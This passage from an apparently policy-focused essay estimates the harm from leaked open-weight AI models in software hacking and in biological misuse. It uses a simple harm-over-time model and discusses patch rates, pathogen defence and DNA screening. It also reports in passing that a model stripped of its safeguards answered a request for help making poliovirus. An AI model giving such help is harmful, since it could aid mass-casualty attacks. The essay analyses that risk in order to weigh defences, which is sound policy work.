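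Open-source software in general seems to adapt much more slowly. Anthropic's dashboard showed 208 new published fixes over about two months in the autumn of 2026, from a backlog of more than 4,000 reported flaws without one. That rate, a little over 2% a month, implies a T of nearly four years. With h at 100 and a six-month head start, the total harm would be about 3,800.

This crude estimate could be wrong in either direction. Maintainers probably fix the most dangerous flaws first, so harm may fall faster than the number of flaws. But the dashboard does not measure how many people have installed each fix.

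Power grids and water systems may be slower still. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise expect the main danger in poorly defended places such as schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. Many of these organisations lack the staff to install updates promptly.

Harm from software flaws may also never fade completely, because programmers keep writing code with new flaws. GLM-5.3 succeeded against six successive versions of Firefox, even though Mozilla kept fixing flaws. If 5 of the original 100 units of monthly harm never fade, the leaked model does another 600 units of harm every ten years.

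Even so, defenders can reduce much of this harm without anyone's permission. A hospital can install fixes, keep backups and practise working without its computers, whatever Z.ai or the Chinese government does. Leakage looks more tolerable in AI than in finance where software updates itself, but it may well be worse where infrastructure is old.

### Biological misuse

A biological attack requires much more than a capable model. Kapoor and Narayanan list other requirements, including materials, specialised equipment and practical skill gained through laboratory work. MacCarthy reports that an open-weight model without its safeguards answered a request for help making poliovirus to start a pandemic. This shows that the safeguards were gone, but not that the person asking could have made the virus.

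Monthly harm h may therefore be much lower for biology than for hacking, but the slower defence in biology can outweigh this. If T is 120 months for biology and 12 for software, biological misuse does more total harm unless its h is less than about one-sixteenth of that for hacking.

Defence against an unknown pathogen is slow partly because scientists can't finish a vaccine for it in advance, whereas a programmer can fix a software flaw before an attacker finds it. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first widely tested vaccines that December. This was unusually fast, yet only about half the world's population had completed a first course by the end of 2021. Hendrycks and colleagues add that many viruses still have no cure.

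*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) uses the pandemic as a stress test of existing biological monitoring systems and explains how they failed. Its proposals range from screening and disease detection to industrial supply chains, so the whole defence involves far more organisations than a software update does.

Some defences could improve quickly. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their customers' orders, which makes an attack harder whichever AI model the attacker used. But this protection depends on continued political support. Toner's example of a screening rule comes from President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In the model, defence only improves, but a policy reversal like this could make T longer.

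Arrow and Fisher's argument for delay is therefore strongest in biology, where leakage in AI seems worse than leakage in finance. The expected harm may be small for many years, but nobody could recall the model after an attack, and a rescue would take months or years.

Restricting biological abilities might also do relatively little harm to legitimate users. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on publishing the weights of models that match expert virologists. Developers might still be able to publish general-purpose models by filtering the training data, a method better suited to limiting biological abilities than hacking abilities. Virologists with a legitimate need could use a hosted model after an identity check.

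Such a ban would need China's agreement, because most capable open-weight models are Chinese. MacCarthy thinks the two governments could cooperate on a narrow technical danger that threatens both, as they already do against some online crime. They had planned to begin talks on AI safety in September 2026.
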